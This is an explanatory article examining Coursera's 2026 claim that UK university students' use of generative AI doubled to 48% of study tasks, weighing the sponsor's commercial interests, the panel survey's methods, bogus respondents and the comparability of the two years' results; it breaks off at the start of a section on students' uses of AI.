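# Coursera's finding that UK students' use of AI doubled in a year

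## The survey, its sponsor and its main results

In February 2026 the online learning company Coursera reported that university students in the United Kingdom complete 48% of their study tasks with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. A year earlier the figure was 24%. According to *New Coursera report*, the UK press release as published by the education news site FE News, the UK share was the highest of the five countries surveyed. The average was 44%, and the US figure was 38%. Educators (professors, lecturers and seminar leaders) had also become less sure of their own skills and of their ability to recognise AI-written work, and fewer said that their university had a policy on AI.

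The 48% figure is the average share of their study tasks that students say they complete using AI, not the share of students who use it. It comes from students' answers to an online questionnaire, not from records of what they did. Coursera, which paid for the survey, sells universities products that address the difficulties reported in it.

### Degrees, marks and rules in UK universities

Most UK undergraduates study for a bachelor's degree, which usually takes three years in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and four in Scotland. They take several modules each year and earn marks in each through coursework, exams or both. Coursework means essays, reports, projects and often a final-year dissertation, which students write in their own time and largely unsupervised. Students sit traditional exams in a hall, with an invigilator and a time limit. AI can help a student revise for an exam,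 but in coursework it can write part of the text that the examiner marks.

Universities combine module marks into a degree class. An average of 70 or more out of 100 normally earns a first, 60 an upper second (a "2:1"), 50 a lower second and 40 a third. Many employers and master's courses ask for at least a 2:1, so a few marks on an essay can matter a lot to a student near a boundary.

A university with the power to award degrees designs its own courses, sets and marks its own assessments, and decides what counts as misconduct. No national body sets the assessments, but external examiners from other universities check that standards are comparable with theirs. Each university therefore also decides what its students may do with AI, and it may leave part of that decision to a department or to the lecturer who runs the module, so two students in the same city can write the same kind of essay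 under different rules.

The Office for Students, created under a 2017 Act of Parliament, regulates higher education in England. It keeps a register of universities and colleges, which must meet certain conditions to stay on it, including effective assessment and credible degrees. It can investigate and fine an institution that breaches these conditions, but it does not write each university's rules on AI. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements, so a survey of "UK universities" covers four systems of oversight and many more sets of university rules.

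### What Coursera sells to universities

Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller, computer scientists at Stanford University, launched Coursera in 2012 to put university teaching online. In its annual report for 2025, Coursera (2026) counted about 197 million registered learners and more than 375 course providers, over 200 of them universities. Most learners sign up as individuals. The company also sells to employers, governments and, through Coursera for Campus, academic institutions. When it announced the survey report, Coursera said it had more than 770 Campus customers.

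A university that buys Coursera for Campus can offer its students online courses, some for credit, branded by the universities and companies that supply them. The catalogue had more than 1,000 courses on generative AI at the end of 2025, and learners enrolled in them about 5 million times that year. The platform also includes Coach, an AI tutor that answers questions, summarises lectures and sets practice questions, and Course Builder, which staff can use to build courses with AI.

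Coursera also markets academic integrity tools as a defence against cheating with AI. In *Coursera launches a new suite of Academic Integrity features*, Maggioncalda, then its chief executive, listed remote supervision of exams, a browser that blocks unauthorised resources, plagiarism detection and AI-assisted grading. He also announced an AI version of the viva, traditionally an oral examination, in which software reads a student's submission and generates follow-up questions to test whether the student did the thinking behind it. Some of these features were still in pilot at the time. Coursera therefore sells AI help to students and also sells their universities tools to check whether students have misused such help.

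Coursera also has a commercial link with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2025, the month of the second survey, Coursera became one of the first companies with an app inside ChatGPT, which lets users bring up its videos during a conversation. The full survey report, Coursera's *AI in Higher Education*, includes two pages on this partnership in a chapter on Coursera's products that follows the survey findings. The page on academic integrity is mostly about the company's own tools, which Coursera credits with a 90% reduction in plagiarised submissions without explaining how it measured that. On the report's download page, Coursera offers it to universities partly as a way to learn how the company's platform can help them carry out a strategy.

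Coursera benefits if universities believe that students use AI heavily, that staff feel unready and that rules are lacking, because each belief is a reason to buy training or integrity tools. The 2025 results suit that interest, but so did the 2024 results, whose message was nearly the opposite. Coursera's 2024 headline was that students used AI much less than educators supposed, and Marni Baker Stein, its chief content officer, concluded that universities should develop AI literacy programmes. When the share doubled in 2025, she called for institution-wide training in AI. Since Coursera can draw the same advice from a low figure and a high one, it has no obvious need to push the figure either way. Its interest is a better reason to be cautious about the recommendations, and about which results reached the headlines, than to dismiss the percentages.

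Coursera has since merged with Udemy, a marketplace for courses by independent instructors. It agreed to the merger on 17 December 2025, a week after it published the first UK results. Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) reported the merger's completion in May 2026 and put the value of the all-stock deal at $2.5 billion. According to Coursera's statement of 11 May, its former stockholders own about 59% of the combined company and Udemy's own about 41%. The business keeps the Coursera name, its listing on the New York Stock Exchange and its status as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. By October it had more than 300 million learners across the two platforms, according to ITWeb's *Spike in AI course enrolments in SA* (2026).

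Coursera's sales to institutions have become more important. Edgeman (2026), in *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reported revenue of $377 million for July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the merger. Counting Udemy in both years, revenue fell about 3%. On the same basis, consumer revenue fell 9%, while revenue from enterprise customers, which include universities, rose 2%. In November the company announced it would cut about 10% of its staff worldwide, according to Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site.

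### From the first survey to the full report

Coursera commissioned Censuswide, a market research firm, to survey the students and educators. Censuswide belongs to the British Polling Council and follows the code of conduct of the Market Research Society, the UK's professional body for market research. These commitments bind the firm to standards of conduct and openness, but they do not guarantee that the people who answered a particular survey are representative of a whole country's students.

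The first survey covered only the UK. Censuswide surveyed 1,000 university students aged 18 to 24 and 501 educators online between 4 and 14 October 2024. Students reported using AI for 24% of their study tasks, while educators estimated that their students used it for 43%. The press release took its title from this gap and appeared in FE News as *Students are using AI significantly less in their studies than educators think*. The survey also found that 21% of students reported not using AI in their studies at all.

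Times Higher Education's *Students ‘not using AI as much as academics think’* (2024) covered the story on 30 October and reported Baker Stein's warning that universities might over-regulate because of a mistaken impression of students' AI use. One reader doubted the students' answers, saying in a comment below the article that only 1% of taxpayers in another survey had admitted to lying on their tax returns.

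Censuswide ran the second survey from 15 to 23 October 2025, again online. It surveyed 4,261 students and educators in the UK, the United States, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. This round included students of any age from 18 up, a change that matters when comparing the results with the previous year's.

The results came out in stages. A UK release of 10 December 2025, which FE News published as *Higher education divide widens* (2025), announced that students' use of AI had doubled to 48%. Saudi results followed in January, when Mid-East.Info's *Coursera study* (2026) led with the finding that 91% of students and educators there thought AI's effect on higher education was positive. The full report came last, and Coursera dates its announcement to 25 February 2026 on its *Reports* page.

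The February release for the UK compared the 48% with the other countries' figures and added the claim that UK students lead. It contained no new fieldwork, so it repeated the doubling reported in December and did not confirm it. The two releases presented university policies on AI differently, as a decline in one and as an international lead in the other. The UK study-task figures, 48% and 24%, are in the releases but not in the text of the full report, which sorts students from all five countries into bands of use.

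Coursera has since published reports on other subjects, including the gender gap in skills in March 2026, micro-credentials (short courses that end in a certificate) in June and national skills in October. Its latest published findings on AI use by UK students therefore date from October 2025, more than a year ago.

### The UK results for both years

The table gives the main UK figures from the 2024 release and the two later ones. The first two rows are average shares of study tasks, and the rest are percentages of the students or educators who answered.

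| UK result | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Study-task share, as students report it | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| Share of students' work done with AI, as educators estimate it | 43% | 46% | +3 |
| Students who say their grades have improved since using AI | 52% | 80% | +28 |
| Students who think AI has a positive impact on higher education | 67% | 85% | +18 |
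| Educators who think AI has a positive impact on higher education | 85% | 69% | −16 |
| Educators confident that they can detect AI-written work | 42% | 26% | −16 |
| Educators who think staff have the right skills to use AI | 37% | 27% | −10 |
| Educators who say their university has a policy on AI | 48% | 30% | −18 |

The rows on grades, detection and policy all record what people said. Censuswide did not see transcripts from students who reported better grades, test educators who felt unable to spot AI-written work, or check the rulebooks of universities where educators said a policy existed.

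## How the 48 per cent figure was produced

Coursera has published the 48% figure without the tables behind it. Readers can still trace most of the steps from a student's answer to the headline using Coursera's method notes, a chart for all five countries and Censuswide's account of its procedures.

### From panel member to percentage

Censuswide finds its respondents through online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a reward. Censuswide's *Methodology* (2025), a description of its usual checks hosted by the comparison site Finder, commits the firm to using reputable panels that remove members who give fraudulent answers. Coursera has not named the panels that supplied the students surveyed.

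Censuswide then screened panel members for university students aged 18 or over and for educators. It normally compares respondents' answers with their panel profiles, and it rejects contradictory answers, such as those of a respondent under 25 who claims to have been a landlord for more than ten years. Neither company mentions asking for proof of status, such as a university email address, so a "student" in this survey is someone who said they were one in both their panel profile and the questionnaire.

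Students who qualified said what share of their studies they completed with AI. Coursera's report charts the answers in four bands, from 0–25% of tasks to 76–100%. It also says that 5% of students were above 80%, which is inside the top band, so the questionnaire probably offered narrower bands or asked for a number. Coursera or Censuswide then averaged the answers for each country, which gave 48% for the UK.

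The published method note gives the overall sample size and fieldwork dates, but not the number of UK respondents, the split between students and educators, the exact question or any weighting. Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population, for instance in its mix of subjects or of full-time and part-time students.

The missing sample size is probably the least serious of these gaps. If respondents were split evenly between countries, the UK sample would have about 850 people, including both students and educators. If 500 of them were students, and their answers were as spread out as those in the five-country chart, the average would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. More respondents would narrow that margin, but they would not correct a sample with too many computer scientists or too few mature students.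 Without knowing the weighting, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the UK sample was skewed in this way.

Censuswide is a member of the British Polling Council. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a member whose poll becomes public to post certain details on its website within two working days or supply them to anyone interested. These include the exact questions in order, all the response options, the weighting and the number of people behind each figure. Censuswide's tables for the Coursera survey do not appear to be online, which breaks no rule if the firm would provide them on request. The rules also may not fully apply to this survey, because the council has said that it intends them for data from a representative sample of voters or of another group, and Coursera does not call its students a representative sample. In any case, according to the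 council's *Making A Complaint*, it has no remit to police methods and does not let members use their membership as a quality mark.

### Turning bands into an average

The five-country chart allows a rough check on the averages. The table shows the share of students in each band and the lowest, middle and highest values a student in that band could have given. The bottom row gives the average of each column, weighted by the share of students in each band.

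| Share of study tasks completed with AI | Students in the band | Lowest value | Midpoint | Highest value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–25% | 13% | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 26–50% | 50% | 26 | 38 | 50 |
| 51–75% | 26% | 51 | 63 | 75 |
| 76–100% | 11% | 76 | 88 | 100 |
| **Average for all students** | | **35%** | **47%** | **59%** |

For the midpoints, the sum is (0.13 × 12.5) + (0.50 × 38) + (0.26 × 63) + (0.11 × 88), or 46.7. The outer columns are extreme cases because they assume every student is at the same edge of their band.

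Two other figures in Coursera's report narrow the range slightly. Coursera found that 3% of students don't use AI, so most students in the lowest band are above zero. Only 5% of students are above 80%, so more than half of those in the top band are between 76% and 80%. With both figures included, the midpoint estimate falls to 46% and the possible range is 35% to 57%.

Coursera's published average for the five countries is 44%, which would follow if students tended towards the lower part of each band. But on 3 March, a week after the UK release, Coursera's chief content officer put the share of study tasks that students complete "with AI support" at 41% in a slide deck, *Higher Education at the Inflection Point* (Baker-Stein, 2026). The chart is compatible with both figures, and Coursera has not explained the difference.

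Coursera may have changed whose answers it averaged. Its report contains a similar slip on another question. The pages on India and the UK put the "global average" share of people who see AI's effect as positive at 81%, but those on Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United States put it at 83%. The report's figure for students alone is 83%, so those last three pages seem to compare students and educators in one country with students everywhere. The average share of study tasks could also shift by a few percentage points depending on whether Coursera pooled all the students or gave each country equal weight.

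There is no chart of this kind for the UK, so the 48% cannot be checked in the same way. The five-country exercise does show that answers like these would produce an average in the forties, and that a three-point gap between two Coursera figures may come from the arithmetic rather than from the students.

### What "complete with AI" leaves open

Coursera has described the measure in several ways. In its February release, published by FE News, Coursera wrote that UK students use AI "to complete" part of their studies and that American students use it "for" part of theirs. The December release, also in FE News, compares the students' 48% with educators' estimate of the share of studies that "involve" AI. These phrases can mean different things. An essay involves AI if the student asked a chatbot to explain one theory in it, but few people would say that AI had completed the essay.

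The size of a task is also open to interpretation. It may be a five-minute query or a 3,000-word essay, and AI may have done one step or all of it. A student who checks the grammar of every essay with AI and one who has AI write every essay could both truthfully answer 100%. Some may also count AI they did not seek out because, as Coursera notes, search engines, browsers and office software now have it built in.

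Counting tasks can also give a very different result from counting hours. Suppose a student spends half an hour reading each of nine articles in a week, and ten hours writing an essay. If she has AI summarise the articles and writes the essay alone, she has used AI in 90% of her tasks but only 31% of her study time. If she reads the articles herself and uses AI throughout the essay, the figures become 10% and 69%. Few students keep such a record, so most of those who answered Coursera's question must have relied on an impression rather than a count.

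Other researchers avoid the problem by asking narrower questions. HEPI's *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026), from a UK higher education think tank, asks students whether they use AI and what for, rather than what share of their work they use it for. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) studied a selective US college and separated uses that support learning, such as explanations and feedback, from uses that automate the work, such as generating an essay. Coursera's percentage does not make this distinction. More than 80% of students at the college used AI academically within two years of ChatGPT's release, mostly to support learning.

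*Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) cites surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of US undergraduates used AI weekly. Coursera's US figure, 38% of study tasks, looks high by comparison. Suppose the other 43% of students used AI for 5% of their tasks on average. The weekly users would then have to use it for about 63% of theirs to bring the overall average to 38%. The surveys differ in date and in whom they reached, so this doesn't prove an error. But it suggests that Coursera's respondents either used AI more than most students or took "complete with AI" very loosely.

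An AI company's usage logs record users' conversations directly, so they do not depend on memory or honesty. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* describes an analysis by Anthropic of students' conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In nearly half of those conversations, students handed over higher-order work such as analysing or creating. Logs can show what a student asked for, which Coursera's question cannot. However, they cannot show what share of study tasks students do with AI, because they miss work done with a rival product or without AI.

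### Whether students report their own use accurately

Students may understate some kinds of AI use even in an anonymous survey, because they don't want to admit breaking a rule or to think of themselves as dependent on a chatbot. The best recent evidence comes from the United States, where the economists Bruce Sacerdote and Mason Parris-Bacon of Dartmouth College asked students about their own use and their peers' use.

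Between June and September 2026, the researchers ran the first wave of a planned annual survey with three groups of students. They reached 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, about a quarter of the college's total, by email and offered each a $20 gift card. Another 332 students answered before starting at Dartmouth. The third group was 1,003 students at four-year colleges across the country, from a panel run by the survey company College Pulse. According to Dartmouth (2026), the researchers weighted this group to be nationally representative and surveyed it from 10 to 23 September.

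The national sample produced the following results, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy and paste AI text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |
| Get problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% |
| Summarise assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
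| Create outlines for papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | about 58% |

The gap is widest for the uses that a lecturer would be most likely to punish, and it disappears for the most innocent one. Students hiding their own misconduct would produce this pattern, and Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon believe that this is "undoubtedly" part of the explanation. They also consider whether students overestimate how often their peers cheat, or had in mind the worst behaviour they had seen rather than what is typical.

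This last possibility could produce a very large gap on its own, even if every student answered truthfully. If 8% of students paste in AI text and each student knows the habits of eight others, about half of all students will know at least one who does it. But by the same reasoning, almost everyone should have said that their peers use AI to explain concepts, since 61% do so themselves, and only about 58% said it. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon similarly note that students' answers about themselves and their peers match well on other questions. The order of the questions may also have widened the gap, because students answered about their peers first, which could have invited them to present themselves as the exception.

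An earlier anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago found a gap for AI use in general. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% thought the average student did. Here too, students may have concealed their own use or exaggerated that of others.

Interviews help to explain why students might conceal their use. At the University of Oregon, Söken (2026) drew on a survey of 334 undergraduates and interviews with ten for *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI*. Only one of the ten felt comfortable asking an instructor to clarify the rules on AI, and others feared that asking would sound like a confession. Their reluctance shows how closely some students connect AI with getting into trouble, although staying silent with a lecturer who awards marks is different from giving a polling firm a false answer. Other students may under-report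 unintentionally. Igor Chirikov, who studied misuse in a large survey of US undergraduates, told Kapoor that students could report misuse only if they recognised that their use was not allowed.

Coursera asked students about AI use in general, not about cheating, and much of the use counted in the 48% is probably for acceptable purposes, such as having a concept explained. Concealment should therefore distort this figure less than it distorts answers about pasting AI text into assignments. If students did misreport their use, the figure is likely to be too low, because they have more reason to hide an essay that AI wrote than to invent one.

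### Who answers an online panel

Errors can also come from careless respondents, who Gallup says do not read the questions properly and give random, dishonest or inattentive answers. Survey researchers call respondents "bogus" if they make no effort to be truthful and want only to finish quickly and collect the reward. When a survey is open only to one group, bogus respondents have a reason to claim they belong to it.

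Opt-in panels, which anyone can apply to join, are the most exposed to automated responses. In a *Q&A* from May 2026, Pew Research Center says that someone running five automated accounts, each answering 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could in theory make $30,000 a month. The same person could earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, whose members are picked at random from postal addresses and invited to fewer than two surveys a month. Pew accepts that opt-in polls can match random samples on the views of all adults, but finds them unreliable for young adults, which most students are.

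In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) measured the problem by putting trap questions to 11,114 US adults from opt-in sources in November 2024. He asked whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist, whether they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had visited the space station, and 18% fell for at least one of the four traps. The share was especially high among those who claimed to be aged 18 to 29, probably because many bogus respondents give a false age.

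Mercer's report is also relevant to Censuswide's checks. The firm removes people who answer too fast or who choose the same option all the way down a page, but earlier studies by Pew and others found that these two tests miss most bogus respondents. Censuswide also blocks repeat entries, checks internet addresses, reads any written answers and chooses panels that identify duplicate devices. It says it is "very confident" in the resulting data, but gives no figures for how many bad respondents these measures catch.

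The effect on the 48% depends on how bogus respondents answer. Suppose they made up a tenth of the UK students. If they picked shares at random, their answers would average about 50%, and removing them would hardly change the result. If they all chose the top band, the true average would be about 44%, and if they all chose the bottom one, it would be about 52%. An error of four points would matter when comparing countries, but the average would still be close to half of all study tasks. Yes-or-no questions are more vulnerable because bogus respondents tend to say yes. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions, and removing those who fell for the traps cut this to 1%.

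A British case shows that such errors can affect a headline figure. In April 2025 the Bible Society, using YouGov polling, reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, with growth among the young. It withdrew the report in March 2026. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* says that YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and that fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few points. YouGov added that such respondents distort results more in hard-to-reach groups, where fewer genuine people are available. The Bible Society had delayed publication for three months to investigate the data, but according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, it could not inspect YouGov's fraud detection and had to rely on the company's assurances.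 Nothing suggests that Censuswide made the same mistake, but Coursera would have had the same difficulty in finding out.

A newer risk is that AI, rather than a person, may be answering the survey. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built a program that completes surveys on its own and concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. The abstract of his paper appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), posted a month after Coursera's fieldwork.

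The survey industry replied that such programs are possible but rare. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, funded a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably did not write. At a thirteenth supplier, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) also reported Westwood's objections that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks careless and dishonest humans remain the bigger problem, but said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

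Later research supports some of that caution. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, such as generating a written answer. When an AI agent played a whole respondent with a consistent personality, the detectors did little better than chance, though a method that combined several traces of the agents' behaviour did better. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends, based on its experiments, that survey firms track keystrokes and include open-ended attention checks. Asking people not to use AI had less effect. Both kinds of check work best on written answers, but a student who reports a study-task share only ticks a box or enters a number.

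For such questions, a firm relies on checking the person and the device. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, calls attention checks, consistency checks and the screening of written answers "the bare minimum of fraud detection". He puts more trust in device fingerprinting, which recognises a computer by its settings, and in panels whose operators get to know their members over months or years. Censuswide says it chooses panels that use device fingerprinting. Coursera and Censuswide have not named the panels behind the 48% figure, so it is impossible to judge whether the operators also knew their members well.

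## Whether use doubled and whether the UK leads

Coursera's claim that AI use doubled comes from comparing two UK surveys. The second dropped the first's upper age limit of 24, and Coursera has not said whether the question, answer options and panels stayed the same.

### Chance, age and wording

Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some of the people it is about. For a change between two random samples, the margin of error at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where n is the number of students in each survey and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out their answers are. If 500 UK students answered in 2025, compared with 1,000 in 2024, and answers in both years were as spread out as those in Coursera's five-country chart, s is about 21 points. The margin of error is then just over two points, while the reported rise is 24 points.

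The conclusion holds under much harsher assumptions. If every student had answered either 0% or 100%, which spreads the answers as widely as possible, and the 2025 survey had included only 200 UK students, the margin would still be about seven points. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the rise. However, the formula assumes random samples, which neither survey had, so it does not rule out that the panels supplied a different kind of student or that students answered differently.

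The wider age range cannot account for most of the rise either. Suppose students under 25 still completed 24% of their tasks with AI in 2025, and older students made up half the sample. The older students would then have had to complete 72% of their tasks with AI to bring the average to 48%. If they made up less than 32% of the sample, they could not have raised the average to 48% even by using AI for every task.

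Including older students might not raise the average. In Coursera's report, 83% of people aged 18 to 24 viewed AI's effect positively, compared with 59% of those aged 55 and over, although these figures include educators. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026), about a YouGov survey for the study-support company Studiosity, describes older students as adopting AI after the first wave of users. But a sample with no upper age limit includes more master's students, many of whom come to the UK from abroad. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of non-native English speakers used AI daily or weekly, based on an Edinburgh Napier University survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Coursera could settle this by publishing the 2025 average for UK students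 aged 18 to 24. It evidently recorded respondents' ages, since it reports their attitudes by age group.

A change in the question is harder to rule out. Most students must have answered from an impression. Survey researchers have long known that the options offered influence such answers, because respondents tend to take the middle of a scale as the normal amount. A student who would have typed "20" into an empty box may choose a higher number on a slider that starts at 50. Coursera has not published a breakdown of the 2024 answers that would show whether the format changed.

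Coursera's report also contains a year-on-year comparison that does not hold up. According to its UK page, 65% of students and educators believe that AI can improve the quality of higher education, "a significant increase from 44% in 2024". But the 44%, as FE News published it in 2024, was the share of students alone who thought AI had already improved quality. Among educators, the share was 72%. Coursera thus compared a mixed group with students alone, and a belief about what AI can do with a judgement about what it had already done. The 24% and 48% both describe students, but Coursera's description of a change as year-on-year does not guarantee that it asked the same people the same question.

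### New users and heavier users

An average like this can rise because more students use AI, because existing users do more with it, or both. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. In 2024, 21% of UK students reported using no AI for study. Coursera has not published the UK share for 2025, so the calculation below uses the 3% it reported for students in all five countries.

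| | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-users | 21% | 3% |
| Users | 79% | 97% |
| Average share of study tasks, all students | 24% | 48% |
| Average share of study tasks, users only | 30.4% | 49.5% |

The bottom row is the average for all students divided by the proportion who use AI (24 ÷ 0.79 = 30.4% and 48 ÷ 0.97 = 49.5%). If the extra 18% of students who use AI had started at the 2024 users' rate, they would have added 0.18 × 30.4, or about 5.5 points. The increase in the rate among users adds 0.97 × 19.1, or about 18.5 points, which accounts for the rest of the 24-point rise in the average for all students.

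The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the new users started at the 2025 rate, they account for about 9 points and heavier use by existing users for about 15. The split depends less on the borrowed 3%. Coursera says that fewer than 5% of people in each country, counting students and educators together, did not use AI. If about 500 of the roughly 850 UK respondents were students, and every non-user was a student, then at most about 8% of students did not use AI, and new users would explain only about 4 points.

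The 24% may also be an average for AI users only, since Times Higher Education wrote in 2024 that "a further" 21% of students did not use AI at all. If Coursera calculated both years' averages that way, the figure for all students rose from about 19% to 47%, with new users contributing about 4 points and heavier use about 23. On any of these versions, most of the reported rise comes from users reporting much heavier use than users did a year earlier.

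Other surveys also measured the share of students using AI, which accounts for the smaller part of the rise. Among UK students, it went from 92% in HEPI (2025) to 95% in HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), and the share using AI for assessed work went from 88% to 94%. In the YouGov survey for Studiosity, the share using AI for study rose from 64% to 71%. These increases are all well below the 18 points in the table. They don't contradict the increase in heavy use, because HEPI's figure was already near 100% and a count of users doesn't change when a student goes from using AI for two tasks in ten to five. But they suggest that Coursera's 2024 sample may have included unusually many non-users. If 8% of that sample had been non-users, as in HEPI (2025), instead of 21%, and the average among users had been the same, Coursera's starting figure would have been 28% and the rise 20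 points.

### How the other answers moved

If students really did twice as much of their work with AI, other answers in the same surveys should have changed too. But educators' estimates of their students' use rose only from 43% to 46%, and chance alone could produce a difference of about that size in samples of a few hundred educators.

The gap between educators' estimate of students' AI use and students' own answers closed because the students' figure rose by 24 points, while the educators' estimate changed by only three. According to FE News, Coursera presented this in December 2025 as educators' perceptions coming into line with students' habits. In 2024 Coursera had used much the same estimate as evidence that educators exaggerated AI use.

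Coursera's Baker Stein told Times Higher Education at the time that educators used AI heavily themselves and might assume their students did the same, which would explain that exaggeration. The later results fit her theory quite well. The proportion of educators using AI often or always was 69% in 2024 and 68% in 2025, so estimates based on their own habits should have barely changed. If she was right, however, the estimates are poor evidence about students in either year, and their agreement with the 48% is largely a coincidence.

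The share of students using AI for research fell from 56% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, while the share using it to write essays and assignments rose from 39% to 45%. Use for exam revision barely changed, going from 43% to 44%. Time management was the most common use in 2025, at 48%. It was not among the top three in 2024, so at most 39% of students chose it then, if it was an option.

These percentages count students who use AI for a given purpose at all, however often. A student who drafted one essay with AI in 2024 and every essay in 2025 would tick the same box in both years, so flat percentages are compatible with much heavier use. The 14-point fall in research is harder to reconcile with heavier use. Some students may no longer think of reading an AI summary above their search results as using AI for research, but then they should also have left such tasks out when reporting the share of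 study tasks they use AI for.

Educators' answers suggest a more mundane explanation. The share of educators who said they used AI all the time rose from 21% to 33%, yet the share using it for their most common tasks fell. Drafting correspondence with students fell from 46% to 35%, and planning lectures and tutorials from 45% to 35%. Setting work for students, also at 45% in 2024, dropped out of the top three, so it was at 34% or below. It would be odd for both groups to use AI at least as intensively as before and yet drop so many common uses. A longer list of options, a limit on how many options people could tick, or a different panel would produce the same pattern. Any of these would make the fall in research less meaningful and weaken the comparison between 24% and 48%, because all three answers came from the same questionnaires.

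The attitude questions are more reassuring, because they show that students in the second survey were more favourable to AI but were not agreeing indiscriminately. If the 2025 panel had just contained more people who agree with whatever is put to them, agreement should have risen on every question. Among UK students, agreement that AI had improved higher education rose from 44% to 68%, but agreement that unregulated AI would undermine degrees fell from 68% to 55%, and agreement that higher education was unprepared fell from 52% to 47%. The share who thought that using AI would help prepare them for future work fell slightly, from 33% to 31%.

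### More use or more candour

The change in attitudes fits two explanations of the doubling. Students who like AI more probably use it more, but they may also be more willing to admit how much they were already using it.

The best evidence that students became more candid about using AI is that educators' estimate of student use stayed flat. If educators were right in both years, students did about 43% of their tasks with AI in 2024 but admitted to little more than half of that, and real use rose by only a few points. The survey also asked whether students had submitted work made with AI without saying so. One in ten UK students admitted to this in 2024. In 2025, 24% of students across the five countries did, but Coursera has not published a UK figure, and a higher figure could reflect either more undeclared use or more honesty about it.

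Yet educators were poorly placed to know. They see finished assignments, not the hours of reading and revision behind them, and fewer than half felt confident in 2024 that they could detect AI-written work. Greater candour could explain the rise only if students had hidden a lot of their AI use in 2024. Even if everyone who reported no use that year had in fact used AI as much as the average user, the overall figure would have been 30%, leaving almost 18 points unexplained. Users would therefore also have had to leave out about two of every five tasks they did with AI. But 39% of these users said in the same anonymous survey that they used AI to write things like essays and assignments, and people willing to disclose that had little reason to understate their total use.

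As AI spread into search engines and office software, students may also have begun to count more of their activities as AI use, without changing their habits or becoming more honest about them.

AI use probably rose, since HEPI and YouGov also found more users when they repeated their surveys. It is much less certain that use doubled. Comparing educators' 2024 estimate with students' 2025 answers gives a rise of about 5 points, while taking students' answers at face value gives 24. The real figure is probably between the two, but it is hard to be more exact because the sample changed and the questionnaire may have too.

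A third survey could narrow that range if Censuswide kept the 2025 question and age limits. In *95% of students and educators are using AI on campus*, Coursera called the February 2026 publication its "first" such report, which suggests that it plans others. By early December 2026 it had published no results from an autumn 2026 survey, though they would be due about now on the previous year's timetable.

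### How far ahead the UK is

The February release in FE News compared the UK's 48% with the five-country average of 44% and the US figure of 38%. Coursera has not published averages for India, Mexico or Saudi Arabia, but it is possible to work out roughly how close they must be.

If the 44% gives each country equal weight, the five averages add up to 220. Subtracting the UK's 48 and America's 38 leaves 134 for the other three, or about 45 each. At least one of them must be at 45% or higher, so the UK leads the runner-up by about three points at most. Rounding in the published figures could raise that limit to five. With 500 students in each country, chance could produce a difference of nearly three points. The UK's lead over the United States is well outside that margin, but its lead over the runner-up may not be.

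If the five-country average was instead 41%, as Baker-Stein gave it in her March slides, the three missing countries would average about 40%, and the UK could be well ahead of all of them. Neither this calculation nor the previous one works if Coursera pooled all the students and some countries supplied more than others.

Coursera's comments on Mexico make the ranking harder to follow. The company reports that Mexican students use AI less intensively than students in the other countries, which would seem to put them below the American 38%. If the countries were weighted equally, India and Saudi Arabia would then have to average at least 48%, which is the UK's figure. Perhaps "less intensive" refers to something other than the average, such as how few students are in the top band, or perhaps the countries were not weighted equally, since the report's text is consistent with both explanations.

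There is slightly more data for Saudi Arabia, where 78% of students rely on AI for between 21% and 70% of their academic work, according to Mid-East.Info's *91% of students and educators in Saudi Arabia affirm positive impact* (2026). If those students average the middle of that range, the national average would be about 38% if all other students used AI less than that range, about 54% if they all used it more, and about 46% if they were evenly split. The Saudi result therefore does not show whether the UK was ahead or behind.

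The purposes for which students use AI do not make the UK look like an obvious leader either.

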